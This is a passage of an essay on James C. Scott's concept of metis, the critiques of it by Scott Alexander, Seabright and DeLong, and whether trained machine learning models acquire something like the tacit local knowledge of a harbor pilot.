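# James C. Scott's metis and the tacit competence of machine learning

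## What did James C. Scott mean by metis?

Metis is know-how that people gain through long experience of similar but never identical tasks, usually in one place or trade, and that they cannot fully write down. The word comes from ancient Greek, and James C. Scott used it in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) to help explain why ambitious government plans so often failed the people the planners meant to help. Scott (1936–2024) taught political science and anthropology at Yale University.

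The book is about forests, farms and cities, yet writers on AI cite it regularly. Machine learning systems acquire skills that nobody wrote down as rules, which raises the question of whether they have metis, replace it or destroy it. Large technology companies also sort and standardize much as states do. Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, compares social media with twentieth-century state planning, and Third Bit's *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026) applies the book's argument to big technology firms. Rob Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, accuses AI makers of wanting customers to believe that their systems make situated knowledge unnecessary. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the book earlier, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017).

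### The Prussian forest

Scott begins with the example of forestry. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony developed a science of forest management as part of a larger effort to make state finances more systematic. Wood was growing scarce, and the treasury cared mainly about how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. That figure left out nearly everything else a forest supplied, because other uses brought the crown little or no revenue. Villagers fed leaves to their cattle, cut twigs for bedding and fence posts, and made medicine from bark. They also grazed animals, trapped game and burned charcoal among the trees.

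To count the trees in a surveyed plot, the forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk through it side by side with boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size class. They marked every tree with the right nail, and the number of nails missing at the end gave the number of trees in each class. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to work out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each class contained, and checked the results against real trees. Foresters could use the resulting tables and some field tests to estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest. Scott calls this achievement legibility, the degree to which people, land or activities are arranged so that a distant authority can count, compare and control them.

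More important to his argument, the foresters then replaced the irregular old forest of oak, beech and linden with a regular one that fit their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted Norway spruce or Scotch pine of the same age in straight rows. A crew with little training could now do the work by following a few standard rules.

The planted forests were very profitable. They reversed the decline in the wood supply, gave merchants logs of uniform size and shortened the time between planting and felling. Forestry schools in France and the United States adopted the German curriculum. In his later summary, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott credits the planted forest with nearly a century of steady yields at low cost.

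The damage became obvious only after foresters had planted the second generation of conifers, because a single crop could take eighty years to mature. The first generation had grown so well largely because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up over centuries. With the fallen wood, the litter and much of the animal life gone, nothing was rebuilding that soil. Pests that specialized in spruce had an unbroken supply of it, and storms could flatten many trees at once because they were all the same age and height. One forestry account that Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters responded by hanging nest boxes for the birds that had lost their hollow trees and raising ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended.

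This loss of yield is firmer evidence of the harm done by planting in rows than *Waldsterben* ("forest death"), the word Scott uses for the worst cases, because acid rain from coal burning was also a major cause of forest death in Germany. In any case, Scott offers the forest as a parable about what happens when a powerful institution isolates one valuable element from a set of relations it poorly understands.

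The foresters also came to judge a forest by its neatness. Scott finds the same taste for visible order in the later designers of model cities and collective farms. He calls their outlook high modernism, a strong confidence that planners can redesign society from above on scientific principles. He insists that this was a faith, distinct from scientific practice, because its adherents claimed the authority of science without its skepticism.

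### Four conditions for disaster

Soviet collectivization and China's Great Leap Forward brought famine, and the Tanzanian government forced villagers off their land and into planned settlements. For a full disaster of this kind, Scott argues, four elements have to come together:

1. The administrative ordering of nature and society, which makes large-scale intervention possible.
2. A high-modernist ideology, which supplies the desire to intervene.
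3. An authoritarian state that is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design.
4. A civil society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

The first element is harmless by itself, and Scott considers it indispensable. Citizenship, public health programs, social security and equality before the law rest on simplifications like the foresters'. He credits the first land reforms in Bolshevik Russia and revolutionary China with freeing millions of people from something close to serfdom. He also thinks high modernism could do good where planners had to bargain with organized citizens in a parliamentary system.

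Scott gives a more everyday example in Cato Unbound. A road in Connecticut runs between Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name tells the people who use it where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and these names are useless to an ambulance dispatcher. Someone injured on the road is better off because the state calls it Route 77. Scott adds in the same essay that large-scale capitalism simplifies as ruthlessly as any state, except that a capitalist's simplifications must be profitable.

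The four conditions explain how such plans start and why nobody stops them, but Scott needs metis to explain why the plans then fail by their own standards. The collective farm grows too little grain, and the planned city does not work as a city.

### What the harbor pilot knows

Scott argues that any working organization depends on informal practices that its official rules neither mention nor could create. Trade unions have long exploited this fact through the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every regulation exactly and production slows drastically. In a dispute at the equipment manufacturer Caterpillar, workers returned to the engineers' procedures and gave up the quicker methods they had devised on the job, knowing that this would waste time and lower quality.

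Metis is the knowledge that the rulebook leaves out, and Scott's most instructive example is the harbor pilot. A ship's captain is an expert in navigation, a general skill that works on any open sea. But when a large freighter or liner approaches a major port, the captain typically hands control to a local pilot, who brings the ship to its berth. The pilot knows the harbor's tides and currents, its shifting sandbars and unmarked reefs, how the wind comes off particular headlands, the usual traffic, and how all of these change with the season and at night. Much of this knowledge would be useless in another port, but captains, harbormasters and marine insurers agree that within the harbor it must take precedence over the general rules.

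Activities require very different amounts of metis. Scott imagines a spectrum with a clerk at one end, repeating the same few steps in an environment someone else has organized. Red Adair, whose team traveled the world capping burning oil wells, is near the other end. Adair had rules of thumb, but no two fires were alike, so much of his skill was knowing which rules to apply, in what order, and when to abandon them and improvise.

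Local facts can sometimes be written into a general formula, but the formula can be hard to use. According to legend, Native Americans told the first European settlers in New England to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A farmer's almanac might give a fixed date instead, such as May 20, but a date that was right for the valleys would be wrong for the hills. The size of the oak leaves reflects how far spring has advanced on that slope in that year. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Adolphe Quetelet looked for a more rigorous rule for the lilacs of Brussels, and found that they bloom when the squares of the mean daily temperatures since the last frost add up to a certain total. The formula was probably accurate, Scott remarks, but it is hardly practical, not least because nobody can tell that a frost was the last one until later.

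Scott makes a stronger claim when he compares metis to speech and rules of thumb to grammar. Children learn to talk by imitation, use, and trial and error, long before they learn any rules of grammar, and a person could know every rule and still be unable to hold a conversation. Grammarians derived their rules from the way people already spoke, and Scott argues that the rules of seamanship likewise mostly summarize what sailors and pilots already did. If he is right, metis cannot consist of plugging local values into a general theory, because the practice came first and the theory is a condensed account of it.

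People judge such knowledge by whether it works, for example whether the ship arrives or the poultice cures the boil. South American Indians chewed cinchona bark against malaria without knowing that it contained quinine. By the sixteenth century, healers in India, China, the Middle East and Europe were deliberately giving people mild smallpox by scratching matter from earlier cases into the skin. This treatment, variolation, killed 1 to 3 percent of those who received it, whereas an epidemic killed one or two of every six people who caught the disease. No one involved could have explained why variolation worked. Scott admits that people who know only that something works are more likely to draw false conclusions about why.

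Scott also thinks practitioners observe closely because they have to live with the results. A shipping insurer can work with average accident rates across a fleet, but a captain cares about the current voyage. Peasant farmers likewise bear the consequences of their own conclusions, while a visiting adviser does not. For this reason Scott calls local knowledge partisan. Its holder badly wants a particular outcome, and metis is the ability to improve the odds of getting it.

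Scott treats metis as collective knowledge. He describes the farming community as a "living, oral reference library" of observations and experiments that no one person could assemble. During his fieldwork in a Malaysian village, large red ants were destroying the fruit of a mango tree. An old man named Mat Isa knew that small black ants were enemies of the red ones and that their queens would lay eggs in the curled dry leaves of the nipah palm. He set out leaves until they were full of eggs about to hatch, then moved them to the foot of the tree. The black ants drove out the red ones within about a week. His older neighbors also knew this sort of thing, and people remembered the trick working once or twice before.

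Scott guards against a nostalgic reading of the story by adding that Mat Isa would surely have used a cheap pesticide if he had come across one, and that nobody need mourn the art of lighting a fire with flint once matches are for sale. He also points out that guilds, and men in general, have often kept a monopoly on practical knowledge.

### Metis and techne

Scott contrasts metis with techne, his term for knowledge that people can state completely as explicit rules and principles, teach formally and check step by step. His model of techne is Euclid's geometry.

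| | Metis | Techne |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This harbor, this loom, this field | The same everywhere: a right angle is 90 degrees in any port |
| Form | Feel, judgment and rules of thumb, much of it unspoken | Explicit rules and propositions in small logical steps |
| Learning | Practice, often a long apprenticeship | Books and formal instruction |
| Test | Practical success | Proof, measurement, verification of each step |
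| Precision | As exact as the task requires | Exact for its own sake, often in numbers |
| Best suited to | Situations that shift and do not repeat | A single goal that one can specify and measure beforehand |

The two columns are ideal types, and real work mixes them. Scott notes that working scientists rely on both, since a proof has to obey the rules of techne but discovering the theorem takes genius and perhaps metis. He objects to planners who recognize only the right-hand column. Usage of the terms varies among his sources. The economist Stephen Marglin, whose work influenced the book, uses "techne" for roughly what Scott calls metis. Scott instead follows the classicist Martha Nussbaum, whose reading seemed to him closer to Plato and Aristotle.

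Scott drew his account of metis from *Cunning Intelligence in Greek Culture and Society* (1978), by the French scholars Marcel Detienne and Jean-Pierre Vernant. The great example of metis in Greek literature is Odysseus, who outwits the Cyclops. Translators therefore usually render the word as "cunning", but Scott finds this too narrow because Odysseus also uses metis to repair his ship and hold his crew together.

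Metis resembles two better-known ideas. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what a person knows how to do but cannot fully put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", and this is as true of a laboratory scientist as of a farmer. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, wrote about dispersed knowledge, the facts about "particular circumstances of time and place" that a central planner can never collect in full, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty.

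### Written rules and trained models

For several decades, much of AI research relied on explicit rules. The best-known product of that approach is the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. Its builders might interview a physician and write down the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". The program's inference engine then finds the rules whose conditions match the facts of a case. It adds their conclusions to the facts and searches again until it reaches an answer or runs out of rules. Knowledge stored this way has the form of techne, in that anyone can read the rules, trace the ones that led to an answer and correct a bad one by hand.

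The method's weakness is that interviews can capture only what the specialist can say. Scott retells a story from medical training about a doctor who was unusually good at recognizing early syphilis but had no idea how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for weeks before the three of them realized that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes.

A machine learning model can learn a task from examples without being given the rule. Its developers still write explicit code, but that code describes how to learn, not how to do the task. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training consists of giving it an example, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and changing the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

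Gradient descent is the procedure of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and estimates the timber in a tree by multiplying the tree's girth by *w*. In the first example the girth is 2 and the true volume is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the estimate is 2, and the error is the square of the difference, (2 − 6)² = 16. The rate at which this error changes as *w* changes is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* will lower the error. The training program multiplies the rate by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*, which becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The estimate is now 3.6 and the error has dropped to 5.76. One more step brings *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. With thousands of trees instead of one, *w* settles at the value that gives the smallest error across them all.

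A large language model learns in the same way, with billions of parameters, by predicting what comes next in very large amounts of text. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that followed, so a probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each parameter, and the program adjusts all the parameters slightly before moving on to more text. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions, using sample answers and judgments of its own answers. Because a model can also lower its error by memorizing, they test it on examples that were not in its training data.

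The model's learned competence resides in its parameters taken together. Nobody wrote it as rules, and nobody can simply read it in the model as they could read the rules of an expert system. It may or may not amount to metis, but the examples it was learned from did come from people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* points out that large models depend on the internet having made earlier writing, pictures and video machine-readable.

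## How strong is Scott's argument, and what did Scott Alexander make of it?

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog has a large following among programmers, AI researchers and members of the rationalist movement, a mostly online community that tries to improve reasoning with tools from probability theory and psychology. His review of *Seeing Like a State*, published on Slate Star Codex on 16 March 2017, introduced the book to many of these readers. Amplify Partners' *portals not enclosures or an ode to legibility* credits an earlier review by the writer Venkatesh Rao with making the book part of the Silicon Valley canon. Alexander spends most of his review retelling Scott's stories with relish, which can make it read as an endorsement, but near the end he writes that he is "not sure what overarching lesson I learned from it".

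### What Alexander accepted

Alexander had often heard that outsiders should respect the knowledge of native farmers, but not that Tanzanians using traditional methods sometimes got more from an acre than European colonists using scientific ones. The Tanzanians grew many crops together in what looked like disorder. Tall plants shaded the lower ones and broke the force of the rain, and because something was always growing, roots held the soil in place. Crops that ripened at different times also protected the family from hunger if one failed. Colonial experts, trained to grow one crop per field, tried to stop this, often by force.

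Alexander recognized the pattern from his own work as a psychiatrist. Some patients become agitated on sedatives, or more anxious when they do calming exercises, and they usually know this and will say so if a doctor asks. His favorite example is the doctor who refuses to keep prescribing a vital drug until the patient gives up marijuana. The patient quits and then can't cope, because the marijuana had been keeping them stable. Alexander expects that a psychiatrist who relied only on the official guidelines would do about as well as Le Corbusier, the modernist architect who proposed to demolish Moscow and rebuild it from scratch.

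Alexander also wrote in his Slate Star Codex review that a good art of rationality would "look a lot like metis", with some mathematical rules that are easy to teach and other habits that people absorb from one another. He doubted that general reasoning skills could replace centuries of accumulated practice, so he was wary of rationalist ventures into self-help.

### From a farmer's skill to a society's norms

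Alexander's most precise objection is that Scott's word metis covers too much. A farmer tries something, sees the harvest and adjusts, whereas cities, languages, laws and customs grow out of the separate decisions of a great many people. Scott treats all of these as more or less the same thing. Alexander suspected a "sleight of hand" between the claim that each farmer eventually learns to farm well and the claim that "social norms converge on good values". He wanted a separate account of cultural evolution, in which useful customs survive and spread even if nobody understands why they work.

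The gap matters because individual skill can make the collective result worse. If every crew in a fishing port gets better at finding cod, the cod may run out sooner. Alexander fears that many competing actors will often ruin one another this way, and he had seen no careful study of when competition has good results and when it is destructive.

Scott's own evidence includes customs that served the powerful. Feudal lords in France found it hard to raise customary dues openly, so they changed the size of the baskets used to measure grain. A lord might lend grain in a small basket and demand repayment in a large one. Scott cites an estimate that the bushel used for collecting the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. The economist Brad DeLong adds an older case in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2010), a debate between Scott and several readers. In the sixth century the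 emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. A tenant of one such landlord, Flavius Apion, wrote begging for mercy over a debt and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. The emperor could not see enough of the countryside to protect people like the tenant, and Apion had headed the imperial bureaucracy. DeLong answers "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the suggestion that local arrangements shield people from the state.

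Scott agreed, writing in the same debate that he does not defend local knowledge "across the board" because local practices often include oppression. He also offered language as a better model of order without a planner than the market. Everyone who speaks a language can change it, and academies that try to control it mostly fail, whereas a few rich firms can rig a market even if it has no planner. This suggests that customs tend to serve the people who can change them. The model explains the lord's basket, because peasants had no say over its size, but not the cod, which can run out even when every crew is free and equal. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented villages that had kept shared pastures and irrigation channels in good order for centuries under rules that the users made and enforced themselves. She also documented communities that failed. So the kind of collective metis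 Scott needs does exist, but he would have to demonstrate it case by case.

### What remains after the concessions

Alexander lists the many points that Scott concedes. In the old unplanned cities, people lived into their forties on average and died of cholera because there were no sewers. The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crop varieties and fertilizer to poor countries in the mid-twentieth century, saved millions of lives. Standard measures stopped lords from cheating with baskets of different sizes. Alexander adds that he grew up in Irvine, California, which he calls the most planned of planned cities, and loved it. After so many concessions, he cannot see what is left of Scott's thesis, except perhaps that authoritarianism is bad and that nobody should destroy civil society.

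The best reply is that Scott condemns the four conditions only in combination. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes him as saying he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning or high-modernist ideology. He objects to planning that leaves no room for local knowledge. On this reading, Irvine is not a counterexample, because people who disliked it could live somewhere else.

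One of Scott's own comparisons suggests that his thesis is also more than a complaint about dictators. In 1918 Thomas Campbell, who thought farming was 90 percent engineering, founded a 95,000-acre wheat farm in Montana with $2 million that the financier J. P. Morgan helped to raise. The land was flat and fertile, and the crops needed little attention. But drought came in the second year, and the government withdrew its price support in the third. Campbell also struggled with uneven soils and a shortage of resourceful workers. Morgan lost $1 million. Soviet planners, who were in touch with American agronomists and shared their faith in industrial farming, forced millions of peasants onto collective farms, and millions starved. Contempt for what farmers know helps to explain why both schemes disappointed, and coercion explains why only the Soviet one was a catastrophe. The Montana farm is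 weak evidence about metis, though, because drought and falling prices ruin family farms too.

The economist Paul Seabright showed in 1999 that Scott does not keep to the narrow reading himself. In *The Aestheticising Vice*, his review for the London Review of Books, Seabright finds two stories in the book, presented as one. The first, which he finds compelling, is that planners assumed whatever looked neat on a map was also successful in human terms. The second is that every systematic plan built on simplification will fail. Scott never quite asserts this, but his case studies go directly from Soviet collectivization to modern scientific agriculture, and his last chapter calls the great high-modernist episodes tragedies. Seabright thinks it absurd to equate the two kinds of farming at a time when the share of humanity in grinding poverty was probably the lowest in history.

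He also objects to the word "fail". Every plan falls short of its keenest supporters' hopes, so the word means little unless people would have been better off without the plan. Scott is coy about whether that was true even of German forestry. The word is also hard to apply to collectivization, which Scott says served the Soviet state well as a way to seize grain and control the countryside. Collectivization failed by the standards its planners announced, but those may not have been the ones they cared about most.

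Alexander later made a related criticism of how Scott chose his cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), he complained that critics of planning always discuss Soviet farms, the planned capital Brasília and the New York road builder Robert Moses. He then described compulsory vaccination, court-ordered school desegregation and the interstate highways in the hostile terms such critics use, as arrogant schemes that experts imposed on an unwilling public. He suggested that Scott might have compiled "man-bites-dog" stories, which are interesting because they are rare. The economist Glen Weyl replied in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy* that desegregation owed a great deal to decades of community activism, and that his own essay had used newer examples. Weyl is right about desegregation, but Scott still picked schemes that had failed. His cases are useful for learning how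 such schemes fail, but they can't show how often that happens.

None of this refutes Scott's claim that formal order depends on informal practices. If the claim is true, it applies to successful vaccination campaigns as well as to failed collective farms.

### Sudden reform from above

Alexander guessed that speed might be important to Scott's theory. Western farmers adopted new methods one at a time and could see how each performed, whereas Tanzanians had a whole system imposed on them at once. But he saw an exception in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, after which Japan's new rulers abolished the feudal domains and built a modern state within a generation. Scott can answer that a disaster requires his four conditions, but that he never said they always produce one. This answer is logically sound, but it gives a government no way to tell beforehand whether a sudden reform will turn out like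 Japan's or Tanzania's.

Napoleonic Europe offers something closer to an experiment. French armies occupied some small states, abolished their traditional institutions and imposed new legal codes, while similar states nearby were not occupied. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, found no evidence that the invasion harmed the occupied states' economies, and no support for the view that evolved institutions are inherently superior to designed ones. They think the French helped later growth by breaking the power of elites who opposed economic change.

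In Astral Codex Ten's *The Consequences Of Radical Reform* (2021), Alexander noted that the paper measures success by income, urbanization and other statistics that are themselves legible. He also pointed out that many of the reforms were obviously good, such as breaking up the guilds and letting anyone enter a trade. That limits how far the result counts against Scott, because abolishing a guild leaves the tradespeople to use what they know. The government needs to know little about the trade to do this, whereas it would have to know a great deal about each field to tell every farmer what to plant and where.

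### Markets and the debt to Hayek

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, accused Scott of repeating the Austrian school of economics without admitting it. Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek and other Austrians had argued since the 1920s that central planning could not work. DeLong, who calls himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, found no entry for Mises in Scott's index and only a few for Hayek, none of them to his essay on dispersed knowledge. He suspected that Scott feared finding himself in the company of the free-market right.

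DeLong is largely right that Scott failed to acknowledge an intellectual debt, but that has no bearing on whether Scott's argument is correct. DeLong's other criticism, that Scott has not demonstrated his parallel between markets and states, does bear on it. Shoppers freely bought the tasteless tomatoes bred for machine picking, because they were cheap. DeLong also sees metis throughout modern capitalism, from the flick of the wrist that gets a supermarket scanner to read a barcode to a lecturer's sense of having lost the audience. He argues that a company that tries to eliminate such skills usually fails, and that competitors who value them take its place.

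In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, Farrell (2007) answered that Scott reaches the same verdict on collectivization as Hayek, but from different premises. Strangers who trade over long distances need common standards, and any such standard discards some of what local people know. For example, bank managers once judged borrowers they knew personally, and lenders now rely on credit scores. Many more people can borrow as a result, but Farrell thinks excessive trust in such measures contributed to the mortgage crash then under way.

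The political theorist Jacob Levy, writing in *Letters to the Editor*, admires both Scott and Hayek and accepts that markets can homogenize local life. But he points out that Scott still needs to say more about when markets do this on their own and when they do it with the help of state power. A high land price puts pressure on a farmer to sell, but that pressure is very different from what American Indians faced from the Union Army.

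In *Seeing Like "Seeing Like a State"*, Farrell (2008) disagrees with Scott about legibility, pointing out that official statistics can also restrain a government. In eighteenth-century Britain, makers of gold and silver wire used figures from the poor-relief system to argue for the repeal of a tax on their trade. Scott himself calls legibility morally neutral. It did great harm in the Netherlands, where an accurate census helped the Nazis find Dutch Jews, and some officials saved lives by burning the records.

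### When to trust local knowledge

Alexander's hardest question is how to tell in advance whether local people or outside experts are right. He admits that he accepted Scott's lesson about psychiatry because he already believed it. Without that belief, he could as easily have applied the opposite story, in which ignorant villagers refuse vaccines.

Seabright thinks storytelling itself biases the answer, and illustrates this with a vineyard in the Languedoc, in southern France. In the early 1970s Aimé and Véronique Guibert, who had never made wine, bought the land and consulted two professors, the wine scientist Émile Peynaud and the geologist Henri Enjalbert. The professors told them the microclimate was ideal, and that with the right vines and modern methods they could match the great wines of Bordeaux. A French guide called their 1978 vintage the Château Lafite of the Languedoc. Seabright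 reports that nobody who hears the beginning of this story expects it to end well. But the Guiberts' success was less purely due to textbook science than he suggests, because Peynaud also had metis from decades of advising working estates in Bordeaux.

Seabright has a stronger case in medicine. He counters Scott's example of variolation with the custom of cutting the umbilical cord with a dirty, rusting sickle, which was still practiced in some poor countries when he wrote. He attributes the great fall in infant mortality almost entirely to modern hygiene and public health replacing such folk wisdom. He warns that a defense of metis needs great care to avoid becoming an attack on education.

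Professionals' intuition can fail as well. In his 2021 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the Goldberg Rule for diagnosing psychosis, which adds three scores from a personality questionnaire, subtracts two others and compares the total with a fixed cutoff. The rule outperformed doctors, and even doctors who had the rule and could overrule it usually did worse than the rule alone. Alexander also values formulas because they make cheating harder. American college deans in the 1920s replaced entrance exams with "holistic" judgment to admit fewer Jews. Weyl answers that experts also use talk of mechanisms to avoid justifying themselves to people who reason differently.

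Alexander still thinks Scott's critique is important, but he objects to people who apply it to everything, and in *The Dilbert Afterlife* (January 2026) he mocks nerds who use the book to look down on anyone interested in numbers. He offers no general rule for choosing between the two kinds of knowledge, but his examples and Seabright's suggest one, which is to ask how quickly and clearly people find out that they were wrong. A patient takes the same drug many times and feels the effect within hours, while a doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was correct. Farmers see a harvest every year. A newborn infected by a dirty sickle falls ill days later, in a place where infants die of many other causes, so the midwife has little reason to suspect the blade. The rule helps least where results take longest to arrive, as in Prussia, where the people who planted the first spruce died before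 the second crop proved disappointing.

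## Is what a trained model learns a kind of metis?

Early AI programs were good at things people can explain, such as chess and rule-based diagnosis, and bad at things small children do without effort, such as recognizing a face. A 2021 essay in Communications of the ACM points out that babies develop in the opposite order. Programs learned to recognize faces and speech well only after the internet had supplied huge numbers of labeled examples, because nobody could state the rules for either. The essay argues that researchers then went too far, making machines learn from data even what people could have told them. One team trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, and companies were turning their standard procedures into data so that a model could relearn them. Language models have since weakened this complaint, because anyone can type a procedure into the prompt.

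The skills that programmers took longest to automate were ones that nobody could write down. Scott's term "metis" therefore seems to fit what trained models learn, but writers on the question disagree about whether it does.

### The argument from know-how

Scott describes learning a mother tongue as a partly random process of successive approximations that correct themselves. Gradient descent fits that description quite well. But a child needs far fewer words than a language model does, and learns from people who respond. Learning in a similar way also doesn't guarantee the same kind of knowledge.

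The philosopher Donald Gillies offers a fuller argument in *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), starting from Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. Ryle's example was a witty man who makes good jokes but has no recipe for them. We find out whether people know how to play the piano by asking them to play. Gillies applies the same test to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Such networks recognize images, translate and play Go, and we say that people who do these things know how to do them, even if they can't explain how.

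Gillies contrasts know-how with what he calls knowledge with a rationale. The Greeks and Romans had seen day turn to night within twenty-four hours countless times, but this pattern does not hold in the far north. Astronomy explains the pattern, and therefore also shows where it stops. A trained network has learned from observations but has no theory that explains them. The network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million adjustable weights, and nobody could tell from them why it gave a particular answer. Gillies therefore would not let a network choose among job applicants. It could learn old prejudices from past decisions, and it could not give a rejected candidate an explanation that would satisfy a court.

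He accepts that the training data can sometimes supply part of an explanation. Deep Patient, a network trained on medical records, was good at predicting schizophrenia and severe diabetes but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine checkups, so having been tested was only weak evidence that a patient had the disease. The philosopher Emily Sullivan concluded that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. If so, some of its apparent skill at spotting disease came from the doctors' own suspicions.

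Know-how is broader than metis, however. Playing Go takes know-how, but the board and the rules are the same everywhere. Gillies shows that models share one important feature with the harbor pilot, a skill that nobody can spell out, but he does not show that they know one particular place as the pilot does.

### Neither techne nor metis, or techne after all?

Farrell concluded in Programmable Mutter in July 2024, shortly after Scott's death, that language models "are not techne, even if they are not metis either". He reasoned that a language model condenses the text it learned from but is nothing like a rule. He gave no separate argument that it is not metis, and he left open whether machine learning might capture tacit knowledge better than the old planners' categories did.

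In *Metis AI*, Xiang Li (2026) disagrees about techne, calling AI systems "techne machines" because they apply learned procedures to formalized inputs. He defines techne as knowledge that people can write in a manual and pass on without loss to any competent practitioner. A trained model meets this definition only in part. Its parameters are a complete written record that anyone with the file can copy exactly, and a person could check every multiplication, so the arithmetic is techne. But a radiologist who read all those numbers would learn nothing about reading a scan. Farrell is right that the skill the arithmetic produces is not techne, because nobody can state that skill as principles or teach it to a student.

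Li's main argument does not depend on whether what a model learns is called metis. He distinguishes two kinds of metis. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, such as the sense an engineer gains from nights on call of how a company's software tends to break. Automation can gradually absorb it, much as dredging a channel reduces the need for a pilot. Constitutive metis is knowledge that formalizing destroys.

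Li's example is an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with stage III lung cancer, two other illnesses and a divided family. The oncologist has the same scans as an AI classifier, but the plan also depends on how much the patient understands and on what "quality of life" means to someone who has never said it aloud. The daughter wants aggressive treatment, and the doctor has to judge whether this reflects the patient's wishes or the daughter's own grief. Li argues that such knowledge does not exist before the conversation, so nobody can extract it and reuse it. Patients change their minds as a doctor comes to understand them, whereas a harbor's channels are unaffected by a pilot learning them.

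Scott had already contrasted sailors, who can adjust to the wind but not influence it, with generals and diplomats, who face people who respond to them, and he counted all of these skills as metis. Li's distinction therefore divides Scott's concept in two and puts its best-known example, the harbor pilot, among the skills that machines can learn.

Li lists five characteristics that make a task hard to automate even when all of it happens on a computer. He gives an example of each occurring alone, but he expects the hardest cases to combine three or more.

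1. Consequential irreversibility: nobody can undo the result, as when one keystroke executes a $500 million trade.
2. Relational irreducibility: the difficulty is in trust, persuasion and other dealings between people, as when a leadership team has to agree about its company's culture.
3. Normative open texture: the rule does not settle how it applies, as when a grant requires "reasonable progress".
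4. Adversarial co-evolution: opponents adapt to whatever the system does, as spammers do.
5. Accountability anchoring: a particular person has to answer for the outcome, as when someone signs a tax return under penalty of perjury.

The paper is conceptual and contains no new data, so its flat statement that AI cannot plan the cancer treatment is a prediction. Some of Li's examples also conflict with his scheme. He uses spam filtering as his first example of a task that AI handles easily, but also as his example of adversarial co-evolution. He also counts high-speed trading as an easy task, although its trades are as irreversible as any. Accountability is a legal matter, as he acknowledges, and a tax return can need a human signature even if a program filled it in perfectly.

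Li cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations doctors at some hospitals rejected up to half the time. But he says Watson failed partly because it did not account for other illnesses, local drug supplies and insurance. By his own account, more data can supply those missing facts. His case is strongest where people have all the facts and still disagree about what they mean, as when a family must decide whether four more months are worth the chemotherapy, which another scan cannot settle.

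### The harbor pilot's knowledge, feature by feature

None of these writers examines the pilot's knowledge feature by feature, so the comparison below and its conclusions are this report's own. It covers a general language model and a model trained on the records of a single workplace.

| The pilot's knowledge is | General language model | Model trained on one workplace's records |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | Yes, though it comes mostly from written text | Yes, and the records may contain habits that no manual mentions |
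| Gained by practice | Partly: mostly from other people's writing, with some trial and error late in training | Partly: from other people's work and how it turned out |
| Local | No, apart from what the user puts in the prompt | Yes, as far as the records go |
| Continually updated | No: the parameters stay fixed until the developer retrains it | Only as often as the company retrains it |
| Backed by a personal stake | No | No |

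A model can learn skills that writers use but can't explain, such as timing a joke, because the text contains the result. But it can't learn what leaves no trace in the text. A ship's log, for example, gives position and speed but omits what the pilot felt through the deck. So a workplace model comes closest to metis in a trade whose work leaves a nearly complete record.

Updating is harder to judge, because a model can use a fact from its prompt that was not in its training data, and some AI agents keep notes from one task to the next. This helps when, for example, a sandbar moved last week. But a note contains only what a person or program managed to put into words, which leaves out most metis.

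Scott's point was that people with something to lose watch closely, so a model's lack of a stake counts against it, even though a bored pilot could still be skillful. Training reduces whatever error the developers chose to measure, while a worried pilot may notice an odd eddy before anyone has thought of measuring eddies. The lack of a stake matters less when the developers have chosen a good measure.

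On this comparison, a general language model is more like the ship's captain than the pilot, because the captain's skill is partly unspoken but isn't specific to any one port. A workplace model could be much more like the pilot.

### Support agents and their assistant

Nearly everything a customer support agent does by text chat is recorded. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about a company's software. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained GPT-3, an early large language model, further on past chats labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to chats by the best agents. Those agents tended, for example, to ask more questions before offering a solution. Managers had been poor at teaching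 such habits and often just told people to work faster.

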